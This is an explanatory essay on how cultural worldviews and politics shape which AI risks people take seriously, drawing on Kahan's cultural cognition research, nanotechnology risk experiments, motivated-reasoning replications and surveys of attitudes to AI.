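# How political worldviews sort which AI risks people take seriously

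## What it means for a worldview to sort risks

Some people fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will escape human control, others fear that it will take their jobs, and others fear the companies or governments that will own it. Researchers found decades ago that fear of nuclear power and pollution tends to vary with people's politics. The question here is whether fear of AI also varies with worldview, meaning a person's settled view of how to order society. If people with one worldview dread job losses from AI and people with another are unconcerned, worldview sorts that risk.

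The three worries are misalignment, labour displacement and power concentration. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims its makers or users did not intend, in the worst case beyond human control. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025), a study of podcast interviews, cites Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of a superintelligent system is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. Labour displacement is the loss of jobs or wages because AI does the work, as when an insurer lays off its claims staff and uses software to read the forms. Power concentration is AI giving a few companies, officials or states control that others cannot check. A government would have such control if its machines could read every citizen's messages without needing thousands of willing clerks.

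### How societies select their dangers

The best-known account of why fears follow politics is the cultural theory of risk. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the British anthropologist Mary Douglas and the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky started from the fact that nobody can attend to every danger, so people must choose which ones to guard against. One of their examples was a people in Zaire who lived with fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites, yet singled out barrenness, bronchitis and lightning for worry.

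Douglas and Wildavsky argued that calling something dangerous puts blame on whoever does it, and that blame holds a social order together. The Hima, cattle herders in Uganda, believed that contact with women would make the cows sick. According to Lord's summary in *Cultural Worldviews and Risk Perceptions* (2018), Douglas thought this belief kept herding in men's hands. They thought American campaigns against industrial pollution worked in a similar way, by marking big business as unclean.

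The New York Review's critic replied that some pollution is real. Vegetables in a herder's stomach do not make cows ill, but most industrial pollutants make people ill or at least uncomfortable. That seems right, and it means that cultural theory can help explain who notices a danger but cannot establish whether the danger exists. This limit matters for AI, where nobody can yet check the worst forecasts against what happens.

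### From theory to questionnaire

Douglas placed ways of life on two dimensions. "Grid" is how far rank and role dictate what a person may do, and "group" is how far people depend on one another. Karl Dake, Wildavsky's doctoral student, wrote the first survey scales, one for each outlook. The scales were flawed because the same person could score high as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian, in which case the theory made no particular prediction about that person's fears.

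Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, replaced them with two continuous scales. *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* lists the statements that make up each scale. The hierarchy–egalitarianism scale measures whether a person would respect rank and authority or level them, with statements such as "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." The individualism–communitarianism scale measures how far a person thinks people should fend for themselves or rely on society to look after them, with statements such as "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." The long form has 30 statements, and the short form has 12, six for each scale. In American samples, the answers within each short scale are consistent. Their reliability scores are 0.84 for hierarchy and 0.76 for individualism, where 1 would be perfect.

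Each respondent's positions on the two scales place them in one of four groups: hierarchical individualists, hierarchical communitarians, egalitarian individualists or egalitarian communitarians.

Kahan also tried to answer an objection from the anthropologist Åsa Boholm, who had complained that cultural theory was circular because it said people adopt the fears that support their way of life because those fears support it. Kahan's version, cultural cognition, is the theory that people judge facts about risk in ways that fit the values of the groups they belong to, and it offers a reason why they do. One person's opinion of climate change has no effect on the climate, but the wrong opinion can lose that person friends. So people have a motive to agree with their own side, and they trust experts who seem to share their values. Psychologists use the term motivated reasoning for the general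 habit of weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants, and not only an accurate one.

Cultural cognition holds that values shape what people believe about facts, so people with different values may argue about facts rather than values. Koçak and colleagues found that the podcast guests who disagreed about extinction or jobs differed mostly over forecasts and over what causes what. Yampolskiy and the AI scientist Yann LeCun both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether mistakes will be recoverable. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers hold their premises, so their finding counts neither for the theory nor against it.

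### Worldview, ideology and party

The hierarchical individualist worldview overlaps only modestly with Republican politics. Cultural Cognition (2011), the website of Kahan's research group, put the correlation with conservatism at about 0.4 for hierarchy and 0.25 for individualism, so conservatism accounts for roughly 16% of the variation in hierarchy and 6% in individualism. The average hierarchical individualist is an independent who leans Republican and feels only "slightly conservative". Yet according to Cultural Cognition's *Politically nonpartisan folks are culturally polarized on climate change*, the average hierarchical individualist and the average egalitarian communitarian differ more on climate change than one would expect of a self-described conservative Republican and a liberal Democrat.

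Left–right ideology is a position on a single scale, while party is an allegiance. Kahan's group treats ideology and worldview as two ways to measure the same hidden disposition, and thinks it silly to argue over which one "really" causes disagreement. The practical question is which one measures it better. Braman, Gastil and colleagues (2005), in *The 'Wildavsky Heuristic'*, surveyed 1,843 Americans and found that worldview still predicted views on gun control, the environment, capital punishment and gay marriage after controlling for ideology, party and demographics. This held even among people who knew little about politics.

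Party also matters because people take cues from party leaders. An elite cue is a signal from such a leader or another trusted figure that tells followers where their side stands. In the political scientist John Zaller's account, people receive messages, accept the ones that suit their leanings, and answer poll questions with whatever comes to mind first. An opinion based on a cue can therefore change when the leader's position does, while one based on worldview should mostly stay the same. Politicians could build on existing divisions over AI. A study reported in Dolan (2026), *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, found that beliefs about AI's economic effects already tend to follow political divides in North America.

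### What the theory predicts for AI

Kahan's standard forecast for technological dangers in general is that individualists dismiss them, because believing in them would justify restrictions on business. Hierarchists also dismiss them, because acknowledging them would mean blaming the people in charge. Egalitarian communitarians see commerce as a source of unjust inequality and readily believe that it does harm. The forecast for AI would look roughly like this.

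| Group | Misalignment | Labour displacement | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | Low, unless disobedient machines look like a threat to order | Low | Low for companies, unclear for the state |
| Hierarchical communitarians | Unclear | High | Depends on whose authority seems rightful |
| Egalitarian individualists | Unclear | Middling | High for companies and the state |
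| Egalitarian communitarians | High, unless the warning looks like an industry distraction | High | High for companies, unclear for the state |

Labour displacement is the easiest risk to sort by worldview. Egalitarian communitarians should see owners gaining at workers' expense, and hierarchical individualists should expect people to look after themselves. Hierarchical communitarians have a different reason to worry, because a technology that takes the man's job threatens the family in which he works and the woman stays home. One of Kahan's hierarchy items is a complaint about the decline of that kind of family. Egalitarian individualists dislike the inequality but also the government programme that would fix it.

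It is much less clear how worldviews sort the risk of misalignment. A hierarchist might dismiss the danger out of respect for the successful people who build AI, or might be horrified by a machine that disobeys the people in charge of it, since cultural theorists expect hierarchists to be especially alert to defiance of established authority. An egalitarian could blame misalignment on corporate recklessness, or could agree with the critics who say talk of extinction distracts from more immediate harms.

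How a worldview responds to concentrated power depends on who holds the power. Individualists should fear the state; cultural theorists expect them to fear war, partly because war moves power from citizens to government. Hierarchists are harder to predict. They may respect the rank, wealth and expertise of a company's leaders, but if the company sets terms for its own government, they may resent the challenge to the nation's authority. The prediction also depends on how hierarchy is measured. Dake's hierarchy scale included support for police wiretaps and a strong military, so a high scorer should welcome a state armed with AI. Kahan's hierarchy items are mostly about race, sex and equal rights, so a high score implies much less about someone's view of the state.

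If hierarchists turn out to be calm about misalignment, the theorist can credit their deference to elites, but alarm could be credited just as easily to their love of order, so the theory predicts neither. Kahan partly concedes the point. The theory expects people with opposed outlooks to form opposed camps, but what they fight about depends on history, which is why guns divide Americans more than they divide the English.

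Experiments suggest that which worldviews take a danger seriously depends on what the danger has come to mean to people. Lord describes one on the Zika virus, then new to most Americans. Hierarchical individualists rated the risk higher than egalitarian communitarians did when the researchers linked the virus's spread to immigration, and lower when they linked it to climate change. The proposed remedy also matters. In *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues gave about 3,000 people in the United States and England the same alarming climate study. Some had first read a news story calling for stricter emission limits, and others had read one calling for research into large-scale engineering of the climate. People with different worldviews disagreed less about whether the study was sound if they had read the engineering story. By the same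 logic, a misalignment warning that comes with a call for a new regulator should divide people differently from one that comes with a call for tighter security at the laboratories.

Surveys connect these values with opinions of AI. *What governs attitudes towards AI* (O'Shaughnessy et al.), for example, found this connection for individualism and egalitarianism. But a general attitude to AI is very different from a ranking of its dangers.

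### Four measures that can disagree

"Republicans care less about this risk" can mean at least four things. Suppose a pollster asks equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans whether they are "very concerned" about each of three risks, and then asks which one the government should tackle if it could tackle only one. The numbers below are invented.

| Worry | Democrats very concerned | Republicans very concerned | Everyone | Party gap | Democrats' single pick | Republicans' single pick |
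|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 60% | 58% | 59% | +2 | 15% | 45% |
| Labour displacement | 74% | 62% | 68% | +12 | 35% | 40% |
| Power concentration | 70% | 50% | 60% | +20 | 50% | 15% |

Labour displacement draws by far the most concern. Power concentration has the largest party gap, meaning the share of Democrats who hold a view minus the share of Republicans who hold it, while misalignment has almost none. Slightly more Democrats than Republicans are very concerned about misalignment, yet it ranks last of the three risks among Democrats and second among Republicans. When people must choose among the risks, the gap on misalignment goes from +2 to −30 percentage points. Labour displacement is the top concern in both parties, but it is not the most common choice in either.

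These figures are consistent with each other. A respondent can say "very concerned" about three different risks, while a forced choice shows which concerns they would give up. Half of these imaginary Republicans are very concerned about power concentration, but only 15% would choose it if they could keep only one concern.

Surveys show why the measures need to be kept separate. Kahan's group has published average concern about a list of American risks alongside the averages for each worldview, because a risk can worry the whole country without dividing it by worldview. Rankings can show sharper differences between groups than levels of concern do. Temple Law's blog cites a 2020 Yale poll in which liberal Democrats ranked climate change third among the issues that mattered to them, while other voters ranked it far lower.

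### Where the scales are weak

Douglas's map had a place for fatalists, people who live under tight constraints with little group support and see no point in trying to reduce risks. Kahan puts the hierarchical individualist in that corner instead, modelled on the cowboy in the Marlboro advertisements, who resents outside interference and rules his own ranch. Kahan says he has never understood how fatalism could be a group's way of life, and suspects that it is closer to a personality trait. He may be right, but the belief that AI will arrive whatever anybody does is a recognisable view, and Kahan's two scales would scatter the people who hold it among the other groups.

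The scales are also American. Douglas herself remarked on their "American feel", and Kahan expects that they would perform poorly if researchers simply translated them. They explain less of the variation in people's fears in Britain than in the United States, which may mean that Britons divide less over risk or that the questions work less well there. Lord wrote a British set and tested it on a representative sample of 1,533 people, where it broadly predicted fears in the expected pattern. Researchers have used the short American form in Britain, the Netherlands and Switzerland. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* describes that use as successful, though its own analysis combines both scales into a single score and so loses the second dimension.

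The effects can also be small. Across 17 studies that used Dake's scales or close relatives, the average correlation with fear of environmental risks was 0.20 for egalitarianism, −0.13 for individualism and −0.08 for hierarchy. Kahan's scales do better, but this may be partly because some of their items overlap with the opinions they are used to predict. One individualism item, for example, states that government regulation is almost always a waste of time and money. Correlating agreement with that item and opposition to AI regulation is close to correlating an opinion with itself. Questions about how likely a danger is therefore test the theory more fairly than questions about policy.

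Correlations also don't show that worldview causes the fear. In an experiment with 594 participants, Lord tried to make people more egalitarian and then measured their fears. Their worldview scores did not change, so the causal question remained unanswered. Researchers have had more success changing what people read than trying to change their worldview, as Kahan's group did with nanotechnology.

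## How values divided Americans over nanotechnology

Very few Americans had formed a view of nanotechnology by December 2006, which made it a good subject for studying how fears develop. Nanotechnology is the making of materials and devices on the scale of atoms and molecules, where substances often behave differently than they do in bulk. Kahan's group surveyed people that month and found that 53% had heard nothing about it and 28% had heard just a little. After reading a two-sentence description, 89% still gave an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits.

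Officials could be just as quick. Berkeley, California, regulated nanotechnology that same month, although its hazardous waste director had never heard of it until the University of California proposed to build a laboratory there. In *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues took this as a sign that people judge a new technology mostly by feeling. They asked respondents how nanotechnology made them feel, from "very bad" to "very good", and the answers predicted views of its risks better than race, sex, education, politics or prior knowledge did. The two questions are so similar that they probably measure partly the same attitude. Worldview hardly mattered yet, as hierarchists, egalitarians, individualists and communitarians all gave nearly the same average answer.

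### Do people come to like what they know?

Pollsters had noticed that the few people who knew about nanotechnology tended to like it. In Kahan's survey, 81% of those who had heard "some" or "a lot" about it thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of everyone else. The familiarity hypothesis is that support will therefore grow as more people learn about the technology.

Kahan's group suspected that this had cause and effect backwards. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* that people familiar with nanotechnology also worried less about private guns, mad cow disease, pornography and gay marriage. Learning about nanotechnology would not reduce those other worries, so something else probably made these people both relaxed about danger and curious about technology. Individualism was part of it, as were being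 male and well educated. The researchers estimated that a white man with a doctorate and more individualist views than average had a 63% chance of being familiar with nanotechnology, compared with 10% for a Black American who was average in every other way. Kahan said in *Nanotechnology* (2008), a Pew Charitable Trusts press release, that people who are enthusiastic about technology and expect it to be safe tend to learn about it first.

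A survey alone could not settle this, so the researchers built an experiment into it. The sample was 1,862 adults (rounded to 1,850 in some of the group's accounts). About 1,500 read only the short description. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on benefits and one on risks, in random order. The benefits included stain-resistant clothing, better sunscreen, new medical treatments and cheaper energy. The risks were harmful particles that people might breathe in, possible damage to the environment, and invisible monitoring devices that might threaten privacy and national security. The researchers compared separate groups because people who answer the same question twice may change their answer just to look open-minded.

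The familiarity hypothesis predicted that the people who read the two paragraphs would be more favourable than those who did not. On a four-point scale, where 4 means that the benefits greatly outweigh the risks, the readers averaged 2.65 and the others averaged 2.66. Even among people who had known little or nothing beforehand, the information made no difference to the average. Kahan and four colleagues published the result in *Nature Nanotechnology* as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), and concluded that they had found no support for the hypothesis.

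The conclusion is fair as a claim about how people respond to reading about nanotechnology. But reading two paragraphs, one of them about dangers, is very different from using a product for years, so the experiment could not test whether use makes people view nanotechnology more favorably.

### The same facts, read differently

The average stayed where it was because the groups had gone in opposite directions. Higher numbers in this table mean a more favourable view.

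| Group | Description only | With both paragraphs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |

Among people who did not read the paragraphs, hierarchical individualists were 0.08 points less favourable to nanotechnology than egalitarian communitarians. Among those who did, hierarchical individualists were 0.24 points more favourable. The difference shifted by 0.32 points, about a tenth of a scale that spans three points. The effect is modest, but it came from very little information, and Kahan's group expected people to divide further outside the laboratory, where they choose what to read.

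In the published abstract, the researchers call this "strong evidence" for cultural cognition, which seems generous. The informed group had fewer than 90 people per worldview on average. The researchers also tested only for differences in the direction they had predicted, which makes a result easier to call significant. Even so, the growing gap between hierarchists and egalitarians met only a lenient standard that chance alone would meet one time in ten. Individualism accounted for most of the divide. Communitarians who read the paragraphs were warier by the same amount whether they were hierarchical or egalitarian.

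Race divided people more than worldview did. The gap between white and Black respondents was 0.35 points among those who hadn't read the paragraphs and 0.74 among those who had. Kahan's group thought this was consistent with their theory, since race and worldview tend to go together, but the gap could also reflect something about race that the two scales don't measure.

Without information, Republicans and Democrats both averaged 2.66. Among people who read the paragraphs, Republicans averaged 2.74 and Democrats 2.62, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Liberals were more favourable than conservatives without information and less favourable with it. So a pollster who used the first answers in 2006 to predict the later disagreement would have got its direction wrong.

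### Who makes the argument

In the summer of 2007 the group ran a second experiment with about 1,600 new participants, reported in *Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2008). They replaced the neutral paragraphs with two arguments, one for suspending nanotechnology development until scientists knew more about the risks and one for continuing it while they learned more.

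About 800 people took part in the first stage, and half of them read the arguments with no author attached. Concern was rated on a six-point scale, this time with higher numbers meaning more concern. Individualists who read the arguments averaged 3.57, compared with 3.66 for those who did not. Communitarians averaged 3.76, compared with 3.63. So individualists and communitarians moved apart again, but hierarchists and egalitarians did so by only 0.06, too little to distinguish from chance.

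This stage also calls for caution because, among people who had read the arguments, neither worldview scale significantly predicted concern once the researchers accounted for race, sex, party, prior knowledge and fear of environmental dangers. Race was still a significant predictor. This test may be too strict, because worldview is probably one of the reasons people fear environmental dangers.

Another 800 people then read the same arguments, attributed to fictional policy experts at major universities. Each expert had a photograph and a list of books that made his values obvious. The hierarchical individualist had written *The War on American Manhood* and *Why Big Government Doesn't Work*. The egalitarian communitarian had written *People Before Profit!* and a book about sexism, racism and homophobia.

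When the egalitarian expert argued for suspension and the hierarchist for carrying on, as expected, egalitarian and hierarchical participants were further apart than when the arguments had no author. When the experts swapped sides, so did the participants, with egalitarians more favourable to nanotechnology than hierarchists. In a third version, participants were equally likely to see either kind of expert on either side, and the two groups no longer differed significantly. Individualists and communitarians followed a similar pattern, except that swapping the experts only narrowed the gap between them.

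Kahan and his colleagues called the reversal "dramatic". It was complete, but the average for every worldview group, in every version of the experiment, lay between 3.28 and 3.76 on the six-point scale, so the experts changed which group was more worried without making either group calm or alarmed. The researchers also doubted that anyone would meet such a neat swap outside a laboratory, and thought a mixed panel of experts more realistic. Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, recommended that the public see experts with different values on both sides, but said someone should first test the idea in the field with real experts and real data.

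The group's third experiment, which Kahan and Rejeski also describe, varied which use of nanotechnology the text emphasised. When the text was about consumer goods, individualists saw more benefit while egalitarians and communitarians saw more risk. When it was about monitoring pollution, the pattern reversed. The researchers hoped that a text about companies making money by cleaning up the environment would please everybody, but it did not bring the camps together. People who read reassuring messages that nanotechnology could protect them from arsenic in groundwater or from biological weapons became more afraid of nanotechnology, apparently because their fear of those dangers spread to nanotechnology itself.

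### Motive or trust?

Kahan argues that these splits arise because people protect their standing in their own group. His best-known evidence is *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017), in which Kahan, Peters and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented study and asked what it showed. For some people the study tested a skin cream, and for others a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The numbers were always the same, but the researchers swapped the labels so that the right answer sometimes favoured the ban and sometimes did not.

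The table was designed to be easy to misread. In an example from *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. The cities with gun control did better, since crime rose in 75% of them, compared with 84% of the cities without it. A common mistake is to compare only 223 with 107 and conclude that gun control makes crime worse.

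People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream question. On the handgun ban question, answers split along political lines, and most widely among the people who were best with numbers. Kahan and his co-authors called this motivated numeracy and concluded that skilled people use their skill selectively, to reach the answer their side prefers. If they are right, teaching the public more about a technology could make the disagreement worse.

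Most later researchers have not found the effect. Persson and colleagues repeated the test in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), registering their plan before they had the data. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, which Persson co-wrote, describes that replication as a failure to find the pattern, but Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) list it as mixed in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. Of the ten independent attempts they count, six failed, three had mixed results, and one, in Australia, succeeded.

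Kahan's side disputed the failed replications. After Ballarini and Sloman reported one in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Cultural Cognition published a guest post that questioned whether they had repeated the original study. Kahan and Peters also argued that small samples of whoever happened to be available could miss the effect. To answer that objection, Stagnaro and colleagues tested 2,355 people from a random national panel, more than twice the original number. One of the original researchers had agreed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. The study covered gun control and four other divisive topics. People who were good with numbers were more accurate whichever side the answer favoured. On gun control, the bias was, if anything, larger among people who were worse with numbers.

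The same experiment also showed an ordinary political bias. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, and still 8.1 points more likely after Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for their existing beliefs about the topic. So the bias is probably real, but the effect specific to numerate people probably isn't, or at least isn't general.

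The division may still have little to do with loyalty. In *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019), the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued that much of the evidence for motivated reasoning about climate change is equally consistent with people wanting the truth but disagreeing about which sources are credible.

Suppose two people both think there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and both hear the same warning. The first trusts the source and thinks the warning is six times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The second thinks the source warns about everything, so the warning is only 1.2 times as likely if the danger is real. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and both people reason soundly by multiplying those odds by their own ratio, as Bayes' rule requires. The first person's odds become 6 to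 4, a 60% chance of danger, and the second person's become 1.2 to 4, or 23%.

The warning made both people more worried, one more than the other. Moving them in opposite directions takes a second message. Suppose another source says the system is safe, and their levels of trust are reversed, so that the ratio is 1.2 for the first person and 6 for the second. The first person ends at 56% and the second at 5%, even though they started with the same opinion and heard the same two messages. Swapping the speakers would swap the results, as it did for hierarchists and egalitarians in the messenger experiment.

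Kahan's group came close to this view themselves. They concluded that people's preference for congenial arguments was much weaker than their tendency to believe experts who shared their values. They offered two explanations for that tendency, both consistent with the messenger experiment's results. People may trust a like-minded expert to know more than they do. Or, out of something closer to loyalty, they may take the expert's position as a sign of what their group believes and adopt it.

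Trust is a weaker explanation when a text has no named author. The paragraphs in the first nanotechnology experiment had none, so Druckman and McGrath's account works only if readers judged an unsigned warning by their experience of earlier ones, such as those about nuclear power. The table test is even harder to explain by trust, because participants only had to say what the numbers showed, whether or not they believed the study. A motive seems more likely there, although some people may stop checking once an answer looks right.

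Another political scientist, Alexander Coppock, doubts that information usually drives people apart. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Coppock reported that when people with opposed views receive the same persuasive message, they generally move in the same direction and by similar amounts. They still disagree afterwards, but no more than before. The nanotechnology results look like an exception, perhaps partly because nobody in the first two experiments read a warning by itself. If individualists gave more weight to the benefits and communitarians to the risks, the two groups would move apart, even though either message alone would have moved them in the same direction. Chance may also explain part of the result, because the shifts were small. Coppock's pattern is the safer expectation for a single clear warning, and it implies that a warning about AI would usually raise concern a little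 on both sides.

### How far AI resembles nanotechnology

AI and nanotechnology have a good deal in common. Companies sell both, enthusiasts promise that both will improve medicine and national security, and critics of both worry about surveillance. The public has to rely on experts to assess the more serious dangers of each, and the experts disagree.

The biggest difference is that most people now use AI, whereas four in five of Kahan's respondents had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Someone who uses a chatbot every week already has an opinion about AI, and reading two paragraphs will probably not change it much. Users also have their own evidence, which is better for some risks than for others. A translator whose clients have switched to software knows something first-hand about losing work to AI, but has no such experience of misalignment in a system far more capable than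 today's. The translator has to judge that danger much as people judged nanotechnology in 2006, based on whom they trust and what it reminds them of. The nanotechnology experiments should therefore be a better guide to how people respond to warnings about misalignment than to job losses.

The nanotechnology results are a poor guide to which danger divides people. Kahan's group asked participants for one overall judgment of risks against benefits, so someone who became more worried might have been thinking of lung damage or of hidden monitoring devices. An egalitarian might blame a company for the first and a government for the second. Such differences are much of what needs explaining about attitudes to AI.

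AI's messengers are also real people, and the public already has opinions about some of them. Several heads of AI companies have warned about the technology they sell. An executive who asks for limits on his own industry is a little like the expert who swapped sides, since individualists may admire him but be inclined to resist his argument. They may believe him because he is arguing against his own industry, or they may suspect a sales pitch, in which case his warning is worth closer to 1.2 than to 6.

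Nanotechnology never became a national fight like the one over nuclear power. Kahan's group had said only that it might, and *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* stresses that such fights are rare. Americans do not divide politically over antibiotics or the health risks of mobile phones, for example. A technology can divide people in an experiment without giving politicians a reason to take sides. They have much more reason to take sides over AI, which affects far more jobs and money than nanotechnology products such as stain-resistant trousers did.

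## Do the same values predict views of AI?

*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey from the spring of 2021 that asked 3,524 American adults questions adapted from Kahan's two scales and then questions about AI. The definition of AI that respondents read mentioned diagnosing skin cancer, blocking spam and predicting what shoppers will buy. The survey took place more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made AI familiar to the general public, in November 2022. The results therefore show how values related to views of AI at a time when few people had knowingly used it.

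The researchers also surveyed 425 master's students who had just finished an AI course at Georgia Tech. They call these students experts, though only about 12% worked directly on AI.

The survey covered four values: individualism, egalitarianism, general risk aversion (caution in everyday life) and techno-scepticism, which includes agreeing that "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable". Kahan's short form, which mixes statements worded in both directions, proved unreliable in two small pilot surveys, so the researchers kept only statements where agreeing meant being more individualist or more egalitarian, four for each. They analysed the individualism and egalitarianism scales separately, so they have no results for Kahan's four combined groups.

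Respondents then said whether AI would benefit them, whether it would benefit society, and whether people should use it, "carefully manage" it and have the government regulate it. They answered first for AI in general and then for six particular uses: predicting where crime will happen, automating work, diagnosing disease, driving cars, personalising news and recommendations, and autonomous weapons. One sentence on the benefits and one on the dangers introduced each use. For automation, for example, the benefits were less tedious work and higher living standards, and the dangers were unemployment and inequality. Each member of the public answered for three of the uses.

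### From values to support

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues analysed the public's answers with a structural equation model, which is a set of linked regressions estimated together. The model treats each value as a hidden quantity that affects a person's answers to four statements. In the model, the values and traits such as age, income and politics predict both perceived benefit and support, and perceived benefit also predicts support.

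A value can therefore affect support directly or through perceived benefit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one extra unit of individualism raises perceived benefit by 0.2 units, and that each unit of perceived benefit raises support by 0.5 units. The indirect effect of individualism on support is then 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. If individualists are also more supportive than other people who see the same benefit, that difference is the direct effect. The total effect is the sum of the two.

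The direction of the model's arrows is an assumption. Some people may decide that AI is useful because they already support it, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledged that a model with different arrows could fit the same answers equally well. The assumption that opinions of AI do not change a person's values was more reasonable, at least in 2021, when AI was a minor subject for most people.

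The researchers tested how much the values mattered by removing every arrow leading from them and comparing how much of the variation between people the model explained with and without those arrows.

| Opinion | Explained with the four values | Explained without them |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 27% | 13% |
| AI will benefit society | 26% | 11% |
| People should use AI | 47% | 46% |
| AI needs careful management | 24% | 9% |
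| Government should regulate AI | 20% | 8% |

Including the values more than doubled how much the model explained about views on management and regulation. It made almost no difference for use, because the model without them still included perceived benefit, which predicts support for use very well by itself. The researchers also advised caution about the figures for use, where the model fitted less well.

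These gains come from all four values together. Techno-scepticism includes worry about where technology is leading, which is close to the opinion the model is meant to explain, so individualism and egalitarianism probably account for only part of the gains.

### Egalitarians who favoured AI

Individualists saw more personal benefit in AI and supported its use more, as Kahan's theory predicts. So did egalitarians, though they tend to be warier of new technologies than other people are. Among the public, egalitarianism also predicted more support for autonomous weapons and for automating work. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggested that egalitarians might expect automated systems to be fairer than the human hierarchies they replace. If so, their support could easily weaken, since AI developers were already finding that such systems could be badly biased.

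General risk aversion also predicted support for AI, and it is odd that individualists, egalitarians and cautious people would all support it more than average. Some respondents may simply agree with most survey statements, which would make them look individualist, egalitarian and enthusiastic about AI. Consistent with this, students who scored high on individualism tended to score low on egalitarianism, but this tendency was much weaker among the public. The tendency among the public grew stronger when the researchers excluded the roughly one in four people who had paid the least attention. The main results hardly changed without those people, though, so careless agreement is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

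Conservatives saw less benefit in AI than liberals did and were less supportive of both its use and government regulation of it. More individualistic people, who tend to be conservative, were nevertheless more supportive of using AI. The researchers concluded that support for governing AI depends less on how useful people think AI is than on their political orientation and individualism, which reflect how they feel about regulation in general.

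Conservatives also made exceptions: they were less supportive of AI overall but more supportive of it for predicting crime and for weapons. This would be expected if they care about who is using the AI. A single question about AI in general would have missed these exceptions.

Support among the public as a whole was similar across the six uses, while the students' support varied widely. Members of the public also saw no significant difference between AI's benefit to themselves and its benefit to society for any use. It seems that most Americans in 2021 had one general feeling about AI and applied it to each use the researchers described.

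### Optimism about science

Techno-sceptics were less supportive of AI. Researchers have since found that the best single predictor of a favourable view is something close to the opposite of techno-scepticism. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) uses provisional answers from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of beliefs. The data cover 40,960 people in 24 country samples, including the United States, with interviews that began in 2024 or 2025. Of the 33,803 people who said whether AI is good or bad for humanity, 57% said it was good. Another 4,730 had never heard of AI.

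Flanders and Nungsari trained a machine-learning model to use a person's other answers to predict whether they think AI is good or bad. Given one person with each view, the model correctly identifies which is which about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The most useful predictor was whether the person thinks science and technology make the world better or worse. In separate models for each country, this answer was regularly among the ten best predictors in 20 of the 24 countries. Gender, the next most consistent predictor, was regularly among the ten best in only five.

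Even so, removing the science question lowers the model's success rate only from 77% to 75%, because other answers provide much of the same information.

*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) found a similar pattern among 1,330 American adults surveyed in May 2024. People who thought that science can overcome almost any problem were less worried about AI than people who thought that science replaces old problems with new ones. People with experience of tools such as ChatGPT were also less worried, while women and religious people were more worried. Neither Republicans nor Democrats differed detectably from everyone else. However, the analysis controlled for views on science, precaution and Silicon Valley's freedom to innovate, and party may affect worry through those views.

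Asking whether technology improves the world is close to asking whether AI is good for humanity, so a link between the answers may not explain much. Flanders and Nungsari reply that AI raises particular concerns, such as surveillance and the delegation of decisions to machines, and their results partly support them. In a group of ten countries that includes the United States, Japan and Sweden, a person who was one standard deviation more optimistic about science was about 14 percentage points more likely to think AI good. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco there was no clear link, yet 66% of those who gave a verdict were favourable, more than in the other groups. The two questions are therefore different, but they overlap a lot in a country like the United States. Even there, the link doesn't explain why some people like technology.

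### Eleven kinds of people

Flanders and Nungsari also tested whether broad outlooks divide people over AI. They sorted all respondents into eleven profiles based on their values and social position. They left AI out of the sorting so that the profiles could not separate supporters from opponents by design.

The least favourable profile was "religious social traditionalists", at 49.1%, and the most favourable was "secular private-choice individualists", at 62.2%. But more secular profiles were not always more favourable. Three other profiles with strong religious or traditional values were all above 60%, while the highly secular "cosmopolitan choice liberals" were at 54.1%, below the overall average.

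The profiles span a range of 13 points but account for only 0.7% of the variation between individuals. Someone who guessed that every stranger would call AI "good" would be right about 57% of the time. Knowing each stranger's profile would improve that by less than a quarter of a percentage point, because the best guess would change only for religious social traditionalists, who are almost evenly split.

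The exact profiles depend on the settings of the sorting method, and many people change group when those settings change. The weak overall pattern is more stable. Flanders and Nungsari rebuilt the profiles twice with equal numbers of people from each country, and the profiles still explained only about 1% of the variation.

Differences in values within some profiles mattered more than differences between those profiles. Among the cosmopolitan liberals, many of whom live in Canada and Sweden, people who wanted more redistribution were less favourable to AI. This resembles the egalitarian distrust of commerce that Kahan describes. Optimism about science, by contrast, helped separate supporters from opponents in nine of the eleven profiles.

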